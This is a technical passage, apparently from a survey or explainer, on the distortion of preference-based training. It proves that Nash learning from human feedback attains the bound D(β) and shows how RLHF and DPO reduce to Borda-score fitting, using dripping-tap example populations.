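Since ℓ is no larger than L and utilities are never negative, putting L in front of u(x) and ℓ in front of u(y) can only raise the right-hand side. Both cases therefore give

σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)).

Averaging over the population gives the lemma. The step that replaces one slope with the other uses the assumption that utilities start at zero.

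If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side of the lemma is at least zero, so AvgUtil(y) is at most L/ℓ times AvgUtil(x). The ratio L/ℓ is D(β), which equals 2.07 at β = 4. In the tap example, the note beats the guide, so the guide's average utility can be at most 2.07 times the note's. The actual ratio is 1.67.

In the populations behind the lower bound, the inequality is almost an equality. Owners value every note at 0 and renters value the guide at 0, so swapping the slopes does not weaken the inequality. Owners are at the far end of the chord, and renters, whose preferences are tiny, are where the tangent touches the curve. With ε = 0.1 and β = ln 99, the lemma implies that a note's win rate against the guide exceeds 50% by at most 0.002, and the true excess is zero.

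### The proof that NLHF attains D(β)

If a response beats every other by majority, the lemma bounds its distortion by D(β), since the best response is among those it beats. When majority preferences form a cycle, every individual response loses to another, which might be the best. A policy that randomises at equilibrium does not lose to any response on average.

Let π̂ be the NLHF policy and π* the policy in B with the highest average utility. The opponent in the game could have chosen π*, so π̂ at least breaks even against it. If x comes from π̂ and y from π*, then

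0 ≤ E[p(x ≻ y)] − 1/2 ≤ β(L · AvgUtil(π̂) − ℓ · AvgUtil(π*)).

The second inequality is the lemma, averaged over the two draws. It survives the averaging because its right-hand side is linear in the two average utilities. Rearranging gives

AvgUtil(π*)/AvgUtil(π̂) ≤ L/ℓ = D(β).

This is the upper bound in Theorem 7 of Gölz and colleagues. It equals the lower bound for large m, so no rule that uses only one comparison per annotator can have a smaller worst-case distortion over all numbers of responses.

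The argument depends very little on KL divergence. It requires the game to have an equilibrium, and one exists whenever B is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it contains every mixture of two policies it contains). The result therefore holds for every reference policy and every budget, and Gölz and colleagues note that it also covers other measures of distance, such as the χ² divergence. It would not cover a restriction to policies that always give the same response, because those do not form a convex set, and in the cycle above none of them is an equilibrium. The policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent need not form a convex set either.

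The sampling distribution μ does not matter in the limit of many annotators, because it affects how often they see each pair but not how often x beats y when they do. Munos and colleagues stress that a score fitted to the same comparisons generally does depend on μ. Gölz and colleagues extend the NLHF bound to pairs that are not drawn independently, provided every pair has some chance of appearing.

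The developer doesn't need to know β, because the game uses only win rates and β appears only in the guarantee. The lower bound applies even to developers who know β exactly, so not knowing β doesn't worsen the worst-case distortion.

### Budgets and penalties

Developers usually penalise divergence instead of capping it. In the penalised game, with a weight λ, the first player's payoff is

E[M(x₁, x₂)] − λ · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + λ · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

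The opponent also incurs a penalty, which counts as a gain for the first player. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive λ.

Call the equilibrium policy π̃. It is a best reply to itself, and its expected margin against itself is zero. An opponent who switches from π̃ to another policy π₂ therefore cannot push the sum of the margin and its own penalty below what π̃ pays:

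E[M(x₁, x₂)] + λ · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref) ≥ λ · KL(π̃ ‖ π_ref), with x₁ from π̃ and x₂ from π₂.

If π₂ is no further from the reference policy than π̃ is, removing the two penalty terms still leaves E[M(x₁, x₂)] ≥ 0. π̃ therefore at least breaks even against every policy that is no further from the reference, so it is the NLHF policy for a budget of τ = KL(π̃ ‖ π_ref). In the tap example, a weight of about 0.06 produces the same policy as the budget of 0.5.

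The converse also holds: for every budget, some weight makes the budgeted policy an equilibrium of the penalised game. Gölz and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers. (One objective in their proof has a minus sign before the KL term where it should have a plus; their definition of the game has the right sign.)

Penalised NLHF therefore inherits the guarantee that its average utility is at least 1/D(β) times that of any policy no further from the pre-trained reference model than it is. However, this set of policies shrinks as λ grows. With a very heavy penalty, the trained model barely differs from the reference and the guarantee covers only comparisons with other models that barely differ from it, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing λ.

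### How many annotators it takes

With finitely many annotators, the developer plays the game with estimated win rates. Suppose each estimate is within ε of the truth. The equilibrium of the estimated game then loses to the best policy by at most ε in true win rate, and repeating the proof with this slack gives

AvgUtil(π̂) ≥ AvgUtil(π*)/D(β) − 4ε/β.

At β = ln 99, errors of up to 0.02 in the win rates reduce average utility by at most 0.017. The reduction grows as β shrinks, because the same error in a win rate then corresponds to a larger difference in utility.

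How large ε is depends on the number of annotators n and on μ_min, the probability of the response that the developer samples least often. For one comparison per annotator, Gölz and colleagues obtain

AvgUtilₙ(NLHF) ≥ max AvgUtil(π)/D(β) − O( (1/(β·μ_min)) · √(log(mn)/n) + log(mn)/(β·n·μ_min²) ),

with the maximum over policies in B. Once n is large, the term with the square root dominates. If the rarest response becomes half as common, the developer needs about four times as many annotators for the same error.

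This is because the game requires a win rate for every pair, including pairs of rare responses. With eleven equally common responses and 100,000 annotators, each pair gets about 1,650 comparisons, and the typical error in its win rate is 0.012. Two responses that each appear 1% of the time would get only about 20 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.11.

Asking each annotator for more comparisons shrinks the bound until each has made about 1/μ_min² comparisons, or 121 with the eleven responses. Beyond that, only adding annotators shrinks it further, because the analysis allows one person's repeated answers to be perfectly correlated.

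This is a serious limitation for language models. Because μ_min cannot exceed 1/m, the number of annotators must grow at least as fast as m². Ten thousand candidate responses make about fifty million pairs. No developer will collect enough comparisons of each, so a preference model must estimate most win rates from similar pairs, and the theorem does not bound the error in those estimates. The theorem's own error term is also additive, so if even the best policy has an average utility of only 0.02, an error of 0.02 makes the guarantee meaningless.

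### What the guarantee leaves out

A policy that achieves a fraction 1/D(β) of the optimum, or 43% at β = ln 99, can fall well short of it, and adding annotators will not close the gap.

The optimality claim also applies only when there are many responses. With two, the compromise from the near-tie example, which gives the majority's choice 64% of the time, has a better guarantee than a maximal lottery. By the lemma, the less popular response is worth at most 2.34 times as much as the more popular one, so this mixture never loses more than a factor of about 1.58. A maximal lottery always gives the majority's choice, so it can lose a factor close to 2.34 when the vote is nearly tied.

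A policy with a good average utility can still give one group nothing. Suppose 51% of people have utility 1 for one response and 0 for another, and the other 49% have the opposite utilities. The maximal lottery always gives the majority's choice. Its distortion on this population is 1, since no single policy has a higher average, but 49% of people get zero utility. In the first tap example, the owners get nothing.

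Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a single score does. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size compare three responses, and the majority preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time, and its probabilities shift gradually as the group sizes change. A policy that maximises a fitted score always gives the same response and can switch to another after a tiny change in group sizes.

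That is a fair advantage when there is a cycle, but it disappears once some response beats all the others, even narrowly. In the example with 51% and 49%, moving 2% of the population from one side to the other switches the maximal lottery completely. A KL penalty softens the switch, but what the minority then receives depends on the pre-trained model and λ, and has little to do with the minority's size. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and leave fairness as an open question.

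### How close training comes to the equilibrium

The proof is for the exact equilibrium, but the same calculation also covers approximate ones. If no allowed policy beats the trained one more than 50% + ε of the time, the extra loss is at most 4ε/β. For example, at β = ln 99, a policy that no rival beats more than 55% of the time loses at most a further 0.044.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses a measure of this kind, the duality gap. It defines the gap as the best result any opponent can get against a policy, minus the policy's own result against its toughest opponent. Without penalties, a policy whose toughest opponent wins 55% of the time has a gap of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Computing the gap requires finding the toughest opponent, which for a language model is itself a training problem.

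Self-play is the usual way to look for the equilibrium, but it can cycle instead of reaching it. In the three-way cycle, a model that keeps moving towards whatever beats its current policy moves from the guide to the plumber, then to the note, and back to the guide. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) points out that classical results on self-play mostly concern the average of all the policies produced during training. Using that average would mean storing many copies of a large model.

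Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, an algorithm whose latest policy converges to the equilibrium. At each step, the model trains against a blend of its current policy and the reference policy. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)), where λ is now the penalty weight for payoffs measured as win rates instead of margins. The penalty in the tap example corresponds to a λ of about 0.03, so the bound falls below 0.01 only after almost 900,000 steps, though actual convergence may be much faster. The proof also assumes that win rates are known exactly and that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, which no language model allows.

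*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses policies with a more realistic parametrisation. It proves that the latest policy converges under a simple form of self-play, but it also identifies a possible stability problem, which it addresses with a modified algorithm. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) also warns that methods that solve for the equilibrium may be hard to stabilise.

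Experiments give only partial evidence. Munos and colleagues used the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare fourteen summarisation models in pairs. One trained with Nash-MD beat all the others, and its closest rival won 47% of the time. A model trained by plain self-play lost to it 59% of the time, which suggests that self-play had stopped some way from an equilibrium, although the KL penalty may explain part of the difference. The Nash-MD model faced only thirteen opponents, and none had been trained specifically to beat it.

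Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the popular method Direct Nash Optimization and listed where it departs from its theory. The theory requires each response's win rate against the current policy. The practical version has another language model score responses from 0 to 6, and trains on pairs whose scores are far apart as if the higher-scoring response were certain to win. It draws five responses per prompt once per round, so they become outdated during training. The convergence guarantee applies to an even mixture of the policies from all rounds, which Tsai and colleagues did not evaluate. They conclude that the theory's guarantees do not apply to the practical version.

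The method still improved the models. With GPT-4o as judge, three rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. But a higher win rate against one fixed opponent does not show that no other policy would beat the trained model. GPT-4o also supplied the training scores, so even an exact equilibrium would have reflected its preferences rather than those of a human population, whose average utility the distortion bound applies to.

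## What the inverse temperature does to the bounds

The lower bound and NLHF's guarantee are both D(β), so the strength of the guarantee depends on β. Most examples so far used β = ln 99, where D(β) is 2.34. Other plausible values of β put D(β) anywhere from barely above 1 to 5.

D(β) is the slope of σ at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β. Since σ(β) − 1/2 equals (1/2)tanh(β/2), this simplifies to

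D(β) = (β/2) · coth(β/2),

where coth is 1/tanh. For small β it is about 1 + β²/12, and for large β about β/2.

An error rate is easier to picture than β. Let q be the chance that a person picks a response worth 0 to them over one worth 1. Then q = σ(−β), so β = ln((1 − q)/q) and

D = ln((1 − q)/q) / (2(1 − 2q)).

| β | q | D(β) | Largest gap in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.02 | 0.005 |
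| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.07 | 0.171 |
| ln 99 | 1% | 2.34 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 0.324 |

The last column gives the largest difference, over all values of ε, between the average utility of the guide and that of a note in the populations used to prove the lower bound. This difference grows with β, so a higher β makes the problem worse in absolute terms as well as in ratio.

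The guarantee weakens slowly as errors become rarer. The guaranteed factor is 1.10 at q = 25%, 1.37 at 10%, 2.34 at 1% and 3.46 at 0.1%, and each further tenfold drop in q adds about 1.15. Without a KL budget, a policy that picks at random among m responses always achieves at least 1/m of the best average utility, so with eleven responses the unavoidable factor cannot exceed 11, however large β is.

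### Why noisier annotators allow a better guarantee

It seems backwards that careful annotators should make the problem harder. Alipour and Goyal remark on this too: less noise means more unavoidable loss.

The owners and renters from the first tap example show why. The guide has a higher average utility than the note, 0.25 against 0.15. With everyone's utilities fixed, the guide's win rate against the note falls from 0.520 at β = 1 to 0.478 at β = 4 and 0.339 at β = 10. When β is below about 3.2, the guide beats both other responses, so a maximal lottery returns it and loses no average utility.

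An owner's utility difference between the two responses is five times a renter's. At β = 1, an owner's chance of picking the preferred response exceeds one half by 0.231 and a renter's by 0.050, a ratio of 4.6. At β = 10 the excesses are 0.500 and 0.381, a ratio of 1.3. When people already pick what they prefer almost every time, caring more can barely raise that chance, so their picks stop reflecting how much they care. As the noise goes to zero, the guide's win rate approaches 25%, the share of owners.

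The noise may be part of what a person really wants at that moment rather than a mistake. Alipour and Goyal point out that such noise, if its mean is zero, averages out over a large population and leaves the average utilities unchanged.

But noise helps only if its effect depends on the strength of the preference. Suppose annotators have β = ln 99, but pick at random on 18% of comparisons because they aren't paying attention. Every choice probability's excess over one half shrinks by 18%, for owners and renters alike, so the ratio between their excesses doesn't change and the unavoidable factor remains 2.34. These annotators would pick their worst response over their best about 10% of the time. Putting that error rate into the formula for D would give 1.37, which is far too optimistic. A developer also gains nothing by randomly flipping some of the recorded answers, because this too shrinks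 every excess by the same proportion.

### What noise costs in comparisons

D(β) describes what is possible with unlimited annotators. At β = 0, annotators pick either option with equal probability, and no rule can guarantee more than 1/m of the best average utility. For any β above zero, however small, D(β) is close to 1, but the number of comparisons needed to get near that limit can be very large.

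Suppose everyone values x at 0.05 more than y. The win rate of x then exceeds one half by roughly 0.0125β. This excess reaches twice its standard error at about 400 comparisons when β = 4, 6,400 when β = 1 and 640,000 when β = 0.1. Halving a small β quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

The same effect appears in the guarantee for NLHF as an additive error proportional to 1/β. Brodkey and colleagues give explicit constants for a learning algorithm with the same limiting factor, so the trade-off can be quantified. The table assumes eleven responses, no KL budget and a best response with an average utility of 0.5. Each annotator compares a response drawn from the current policy with another chosen at random. Each entry is the average utility the algorithm guarantees with 95% probability.

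| β | Unlimited annotators | 100 million | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.353 | no guarantee |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.460 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.447 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.373 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

With a million annotators, the best β is between 1 and 2. With a hundred million, it drops to about 0.6, because noise does less harm when there are more data. The constants in the bound are loose, so the actual policy would probably do better than the last column shows, and the best β for a given number of annotators may be lower than these values.

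Brodkey and colleagues also ran simulations that show the cost of noise at a small scale. They took people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and generated one comparison per person, about 3,000 for each training run. At β = 1/2 and β = 1, where D(β) is at most 1.08, their algorithm did slightly worse than picking a coffee at random when it drew its pairs uniformly. (They scored each policy by the group of drinkers it served worst.)

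### The range of utilities

Choices depend on β only through its product with a utility difference, so a value of β has no meaning until the range of the utilities is fixed. With the usual range of 0 to 1, choosing a value of β means assuming that nobody's preference between any two responses is strong enough to push their error rate below q.

How restrictive that is depends on the list of responses. If no annotator's utilities for two responses on the list differ by more than r, the proof of NLHF's guarantee can use the chord from 0 to βr instead of 0 to β, and the factor falls to D(βr). At β = 10 and r = 0.2, for example, the factor is D(2) = 1.31 instead of D(10) = 5.00. The relevant value, βr, therefore depends partly on the prompt. Ten competent answers to a factual question may leave little room for distortion, even if annotators are very reliable. There is much more room when some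 people find an answer essential and others find it worthless.

More generally, Alipour and Goyal consider distortion an unstable criterion because it is a ratio of utilities, while people choose according to differences in utility. For example, if everyone values one response at 0.1 and another at 0.01, choosing the second reduces utility by a factor of ten. Yet at β = 4 the second wins 41% of comparisons, since the difference is only 0.09. They suggest looking for a better way to evaluate rules. One alternative they discuss is the model in *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024), in which each candidate has a cost to each voter and choices depend on the ratio of two costs. Multiplying every cost by the same number then changes neither the choices nor the distortion, so the mismatch disappears.

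### Other choice curves

People may not choose according to a logistic curve. If the errors in perceived utility follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one, the curve is the cumulative normal distribution (the probit model). Halpern and colleagues show that, among symmetric curves, only a linear one lets win rates identify average utility. Like Gölz and colleagues, they give the size of the loss only for the logistic curve. The two proofs by Gölz and colleagues extend to other curves with little change.

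Let F(d) be the probability that a person picks x over y when u(x) − u(y) = d, with the amount of noise already included in F. Assume that F(−d) = 1 − F(d), that F is increasing with a finite slope at zero, and that it is concave for d between 0 and 1. Then:

- For d ≥ 0, F lies below its tangent at zero, so F(d) − 1/2 ≤ F′(0)d.
- For d < 0, symmetry makes F convex, so it lies below its chord and F(d) − 1/2 ≤ (F(1) − 1/2)d.

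These inequalities replace the two slopes in the linearisation lemma, and the rest of the proof for NLHF is unchanged. For the lower bound, set S = F(1) − 1/2 and s = F(ε) − 1/2 and choose the shares of owners and renters as before. Every comparison is again a fair coin toss, and the guide is worth s/(εS) times as much as a note. As ε shrinks, this ratio approaches F′(0)/S. With many responses, the smallest distortion any rule can guarantee is therefore

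F′(0) / (F(1) − 1/2).

For the logistic curve, F(d) = σ(βd) and the formula gives D(β). For a linear curve, the slope at zero equals the average slope, so the factor is 1. For the probit, it depends on q as follows:

| q | Logistic | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.34 | 1.89 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3.46 | 2.47 | 1 |

The choice between logistic and probit hardly affects the guarantee at an error rate of 10%, but changes it by 40% at an error rate of 0.1%. A developer who sees people's choices but doesn't know their utilities would have trouble telling the two curves apart.

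NLHF does not require that decision. The same policy attains whichever factor is correct, so the developer doesn't need to know β or the shape of F.

The concavity assumption matters, though. Suppose people cannot perceive utility differences below 0.05 and toss a coin instead. A response worth 0.04 to everyone then ties with a response worth nothing to anyone, and the ratio between them is infinite. The absolute loss is at most 0.04, so the ratio greatly exaggerates the harm here.

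### Annotators with different β

The assumption that everyone shares the same β also determines how the model compares preferences across people. If one person chooses more reliably than another, the model assigns that person stronger preferences.

Suppose half the population are owners, who pick the guide over the note 88% of the time, and half are renters, who pick the note 73% of the time. Here are two explanations of those choices:

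| | Owners prefer the guide by | Renters prefer the note by | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.25 | Guide, by 0.125 |
| β = 8 for owners, 2 for renters | 0.25 | 0.50 | Note, by 0.125 |

In the second row, renters care twice as much as owners but read the responses in a hurry. Both rows predict the same choices from every individual, and the usual analysis assumes the first.

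Unknown variation in β also weakens the guarantee. If each person's β lies somewhere between β₁ and a larger value β₂, the argument from the previous subsection gives a factor of

(β₂/β₁) · D(β₁).

When β ranges from 2 to 8 across annotators, the bound is 5.25, which is worse than the 4.00 if everyone had β = 8. In the worst case, the people with the strongest preferences choose least reliably. For example, hurried owners badly need the guide, while careful renters slightly prefer a note.

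The damage is smaller if reliability is unrelated to what people want. The population then behaves as if everyone shared a single curve, the average of the individual ones, and the formula for general F applies. For example, if half the population has β = 2 and half has β = 8, the factor is 2.84, which is still higher than the 2.53 if everyone had the average β of 5.

### What data can say about β

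The value ln 99 is an illustration, not an estimate, and Brodkey and colleagues likewise chose the values of β in their simulations.

Win rates give a lower bound on β. With utilities between 0 and 1, no one picks any response with a probability above σ(β), so if x beats y in a share w of comparisons, β must be at least ln(w/(1 − w)). A single pair with a 95% win rate implies that β is at least 2.94 and D(β) at least 1.64. A developer who hopes for a factor near 1.08 has to assume that no response ever wins more than 73% of its comparisons with another, even when a good answer is compared with gibberish.

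However, win rates cannot set an upper limit on β. If one population fits the data, so does one with ten times the β and a tenth of the utilities. Comparison data can therefore rule out a small D(β) but not a large one. An upper limit has to come from another source, such as a judgement about how much any one person's utilities for the listed responses could differ.

Datasets usually report agreement between annotators, but it is a poor substitute for an estimate of β. In the MultiPref data that Jha analysed, the two experts disagreed about as often as if each had picked one of the two responses at random, which would put β at zero. But unanimous experts and unanimous crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If all four annotators had the same tastes and the same chance of picking the better response on every item, this rate would imply a chance of about 82%, and β times the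 utility difference would be about 1.5. Neither calculation is a serious estimate of β, because annotators who want different things disagree even when each is perfectly consistent.

Asking people about the same pair again, after they have forgotten their first answer, would remove differences in taste. If they changed their answer 10% of the time on a pair about which they all felt equally strongly, β times the utility difference would be 2.9, so β would be at least 2.9 and D(β) at least 1.61. To turn these lower bounds into estimates, the researcher would need a pair that spans the full range of utility. On such an easy pair, most errors would probably be lapses of attention, which don't reduce the unavoidable loss.

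Even a good estimate of β would give only the worst-case distortion, and the coffee simulations suggest that distortion in real populations can be much lower. Brodkey and colleagues compared NLHF with the best policy for each of six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population. The ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.27 at β = 4, where D(β) is 2.07, and 1.28 with no noise, where D(β) is infinite. However, the experiment left little room for large ratios, because a KL budget of 0.5 kept every policy fairly close to a random choice among the four coffees, which itself had a ratio of only 1.12.

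## How far RLHF and DPO fall short of the optimum

NLHF attains D(β), but the usual way to train on comparisons is RLHF or a shortcut to it called direct preference optimization (DPO). Both fit a single reward to all annotators' choices. Without a KL budget, their worst-case distortion is at most about twice that of NLHF. With a KL budget, it can grow exponentially in β, but only if annotators mostly compare responses that the pre-trained model would almost never give.

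### One reward for everybody

RLHF has two steps. In the first, the developer assumes that a single Bradley-Terry model produced all the picks, and gives each response x a reward r(x) so as to make the observed picks as probable as possible. These maximum-likelihood rewards maximise

Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

with one term per comparison. As with utilities, only differences between rewards matter. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted rewards as the utilities of a "mythical" user who best explains the data. No actual annotator need resemble this user.

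The second step trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference policy. With a penalty weight λ, it maximises E[r(x)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the solution is

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ).

Training therefore multiplies each of the pre-trained model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. As λ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. A hard budget gives the same family of policies, as it does for NLHF.

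DPO has no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy directly to maximise

Σ log σ( λ log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − λ log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ).

If we write r̂(x) for λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), the DPO objective is the same as the first step of RLHF, with r̂ in place of r. The best r̂ is therefore the RLHF reward up to a constant, and solving for π gives the RLHF policy. Gölz and colleagues note that this argument holds even if annotators disagree, so every bound below applies to both methods. The argument requires that the policy can take any distribution over the responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines the assumption behind the equivalence and how it can fail.

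A single Bradley-Terry model fits the three win rates of the owners and renters in the first tap example almost perfectly. With the same KL budget of 0.5, RLHF's probability for each response matches NLHF's to the nearest percentage point. The methods differ when no single set of rewards can reproduce the win rates.

### Fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score

When no rewards fit exactly, maximum likelihood has to compromise, and the compromise turns out to be an old voting rule. The Borda score of a response is the share of comparisons it wins against opponents drawn from μ:

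BC(x) = Σ_y μ(y) · p(x ≻ y),

where a response ties with itself. With unlimited annotators, setting the derivative of the likelihood with respect to r(x) to zero gives

Σ_y μ(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = BC(x).

The left side is the share of wins that the fitted model predicts for x, so the model must match every response's overall share, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. For every response x, the left side equals f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ_y μ(y) · σ(t − r(y)) is strictly increasing. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted reward, and RLHF without a KL budget returns the Borda winner.

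Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Zermelo and list Bradley and Terry among those who rediscovered it. They add that the Borda rule tends to favour responses that are widely acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate.

The Borda score depends on μ, unlike a maximal lottery. Take the three-way cycle from the section on NLHF, where the guide beats the note, the note beats the plumber and the plumber beats the guide. If annotators see all three equally often, the Borda scores are 0.515 for the guide, 0.530 for the note and 0.455 for the plumber. RLHF then gives the note, which has the highest average utility at 0.55, while the maximal lottery has an average utility of 0.50. So a better worst case does not make NLHF better on every population. But if nearly every opponent is the guide, the same population gives the plumber the highest score, although its average utility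 of 0.425 is the lowest of the three.

Developers sometimes collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Alipour and Goyal prove that this rule's distortion is at most 2D(β), and at least roughly β when β is large. The Borda rule has about the same worst-case distortion, so discarding the margins does not improve the worst case.

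### The worst case without a KL budget

Let x̂ be the Borda winner, x* the response with the highest average utility, and AvgUtil(μ) the average utility of a response drawn from μ. The average Borda score over μ is exactly 1/2, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The Borda winner therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with random draws from μ, and the linearisation lemma (the inequality behind NLHF's guarantee) gives

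AvgUtil(μ) ≤ D(β) · AvgUtil(x̂).

This compares x̂ with a typical response, but the benchmark is the best one. Gölz and colleagues bridge the gap by applying the lemma to both Borda scores. Since x̂ scores at least as high as x*, they obtain

AvgUtil(x*) ≤ D(β) · AvgUtil(x̂) + (D(β) − 1) · AvgUtil(μ).

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives a distortion of at most D(β)², or 5.50 at β = ln 99.

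Alipour and Goyal improve this for larger β. They in effect compare both responses with a hypothetical response that has zero utility for everyone. For a person whose utility for the opponent is z, the hypothetical response would beat the opponent with probability σ(−βz).

- If x̂ is worth w to this person, its chance of winning is higher than that by at most (β/4)w, because the curve is nowhere steeper than at zero.
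- If x* is worth v, its chance is higher by at least (σ(β) − 1/2)(v − z). When v is at least z, this follows because σ is concave above zero. When v is smaller than z, the expression is negative and the statement is trivial.

The imaginary response cancels when we average over people and opponents and compare the two Borda scores. What remains is

AvgUtil(x*) ≤ D(β) · AvgUtil(x̂) + AvgUtil(μ),

which, combined with the first inequality, gives a distortion of at most 2D(β). Alipour and Goyal state the result for equally weighted opponents, but nothing in these steps depends on the weights. The new bound is smaller than the old one once D(β) exceeds 2, which happens at β of about 3.8. At β = ln 99 it is 4.69.

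A population of three groups shows that RLHF can really do worse than D(β). One of the three responses is now a link to a repair video:

| | Guide | Video | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to owners who like videos (18.7%) | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to other owners (14.5%) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Utility to renters (66.8%) | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Average utility | 0.252 | 0.187 | 0.085 |

At β = ln 99, the guide ties almost exactly with the video, and annotators pick the note over the video 50.4% of the time. Suppose that 98% of the responses annotators see are videos, with 1% each for the guide and the note. A response's Borda score is then close to its win rate against the video. RLHF returns the note because its Borda score is 0.503 and the guide's is 0.501, even though the guide is worth 2.97 times as much.

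The guide would win 57% of its comparisons with the note, but annotators hardly ever see that pair. They mostly compare each with the video, and both comparisons are near-ties even though the guide has a higher average utility than the video, and the video a higher one than the note. These two differences in utility add up. A maximal lottery would select the guide, and so would RLHF if annotators saw the three responses equally often.

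Such a lopsided μ can arise unintentionally. If the list contained 98 paraphrases of the video message, one guide and one note, sampling every text equally often would produce the same scores. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-copies as a natural problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer.

Gölz and colleagues derive a general lower bound from this family. Let γ be the amount by which the first group prefers the video to the guide (0.43 in the table). As the utilities for the note shrink towards zero, the ratio approaches

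D(β) · [ 1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − 1/2)/(σ(β) − 1/2) ].

For every γ strictly between 0 and 1 the bracket is larger than 1, so RLHF cannot match NLHF's guarantee at any β. The best γ gives these values:

| β | Optimal rule | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.68 | 4.15 |
| ln 99 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

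As β grows, the bracket approaches 2, and the lower and upper bounds both approach β. For very reliable annotators, RLHF's worst case is therefore twice the optimum. For noisy ones the difference is negligible, so a developer who believed β was near 1 would have little reason to switch from RLHF on these grounds.

### When annotators compare what the model never gives

Under a KL budget, however, the policy may be unable to give the Borda winner. The order of the remaining responses then matters, and the fitted order can be badly wrong.

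Here is another population for the dripping tap, again with β = ln 99:

| | Illustrated guide | Text-only guide | Plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to most people (96%) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Utility to the rest (4%) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.96 | 0.192 | 0.04 |

Suppose a stronger model wrote most of the responses in the comparison data, so that 98% of them are illustrated guides. The pre-trained model cannot draw. It gives the text-only guide half the time and recommends a plumber the other half. A KL budget of log 2, about 0.69, allows any mixture of these two responses.

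The best policy is to give the text-only guide, which would beat recommending a plumber in 69% of direct comparisons. But only one comparison in 5,000 is between those two responses. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from comparisons with the illustrated guide, where the plumber wins 4.9% of the time and the text-only guide wins 4.4%. The plumber's Borda score is slightly higher, at 0.056 against 0.055, so RLHF always recommends a plumber. This policy has an average utility of 0.04, well below the untrained model's 0.116. The best policy's average utility is 0.192, which is 4.8 times as high as RLHF's.

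The misordering arises because the curve σ is nearly flat when one option is much better than the other. For 96% of people, the illustrated guide is so much better that raising a competitor's utility from 0 to 0.2 raises their chance of picking it over the guide only from 1% to 2.5%. The other 4% have no use for the guide, which puts them on the steep part of the curve, and their chance of picking the competitor jumps from 50% to 99% if it is the plumber. That jump outweighs the small rise among the other 96%.

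The loss can be larger in more extreme populations. If the majority's utility for the text-only guide and the minority's utility for the plumber both shrink towards zero, and the group sizes give the two responses almost the same Borda score, the ratio of their average utilities approaches cosh²(β/2), which is the slope of σ at 0 divided by its slope at β. This ratio is 25 at β = ln 99 and about 5,500 at β = 10. It can't be exceeded when both members of each pair are drawn independently from μ, because a unit of utility never changes a win rate by more than the slope at 0 implies or by less than the slope at β implies. A response with a higher Borda score therefore always has at least 1/cosh²(β/2) times the average utility of the other.

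Gölz and colleagues were the first to prove exponential growth, using a population of the same kind. A share of 10/(10 + e^β) has utility 1 for a response b and 0 for everything else. Everyone else has utility 1/β for a response a, 0 for b, and 1 for each of at least 4e^β further responses c₁, c₂ and so on. Annotators see all responses equally often, so nearly every opponent is one of the c's. Against these, the minority raises b's Borda score relative to a's by at least a third of the minority's share, for β of 2 or more. The majority lowers it by at most e/10, or 0.27, of the same share. So b gets the higher reward, although a is worth e^β/(10β) times as much. (In the shorter proof in the body of the paper, some exponents have lost their minus sign; the appendix has them right.)

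With these constants, the ratio is 2.2 at β = ln 99, which is below D(β). At β = 10 it reaches 220, whereas NLHF guarantees a factor of 5.

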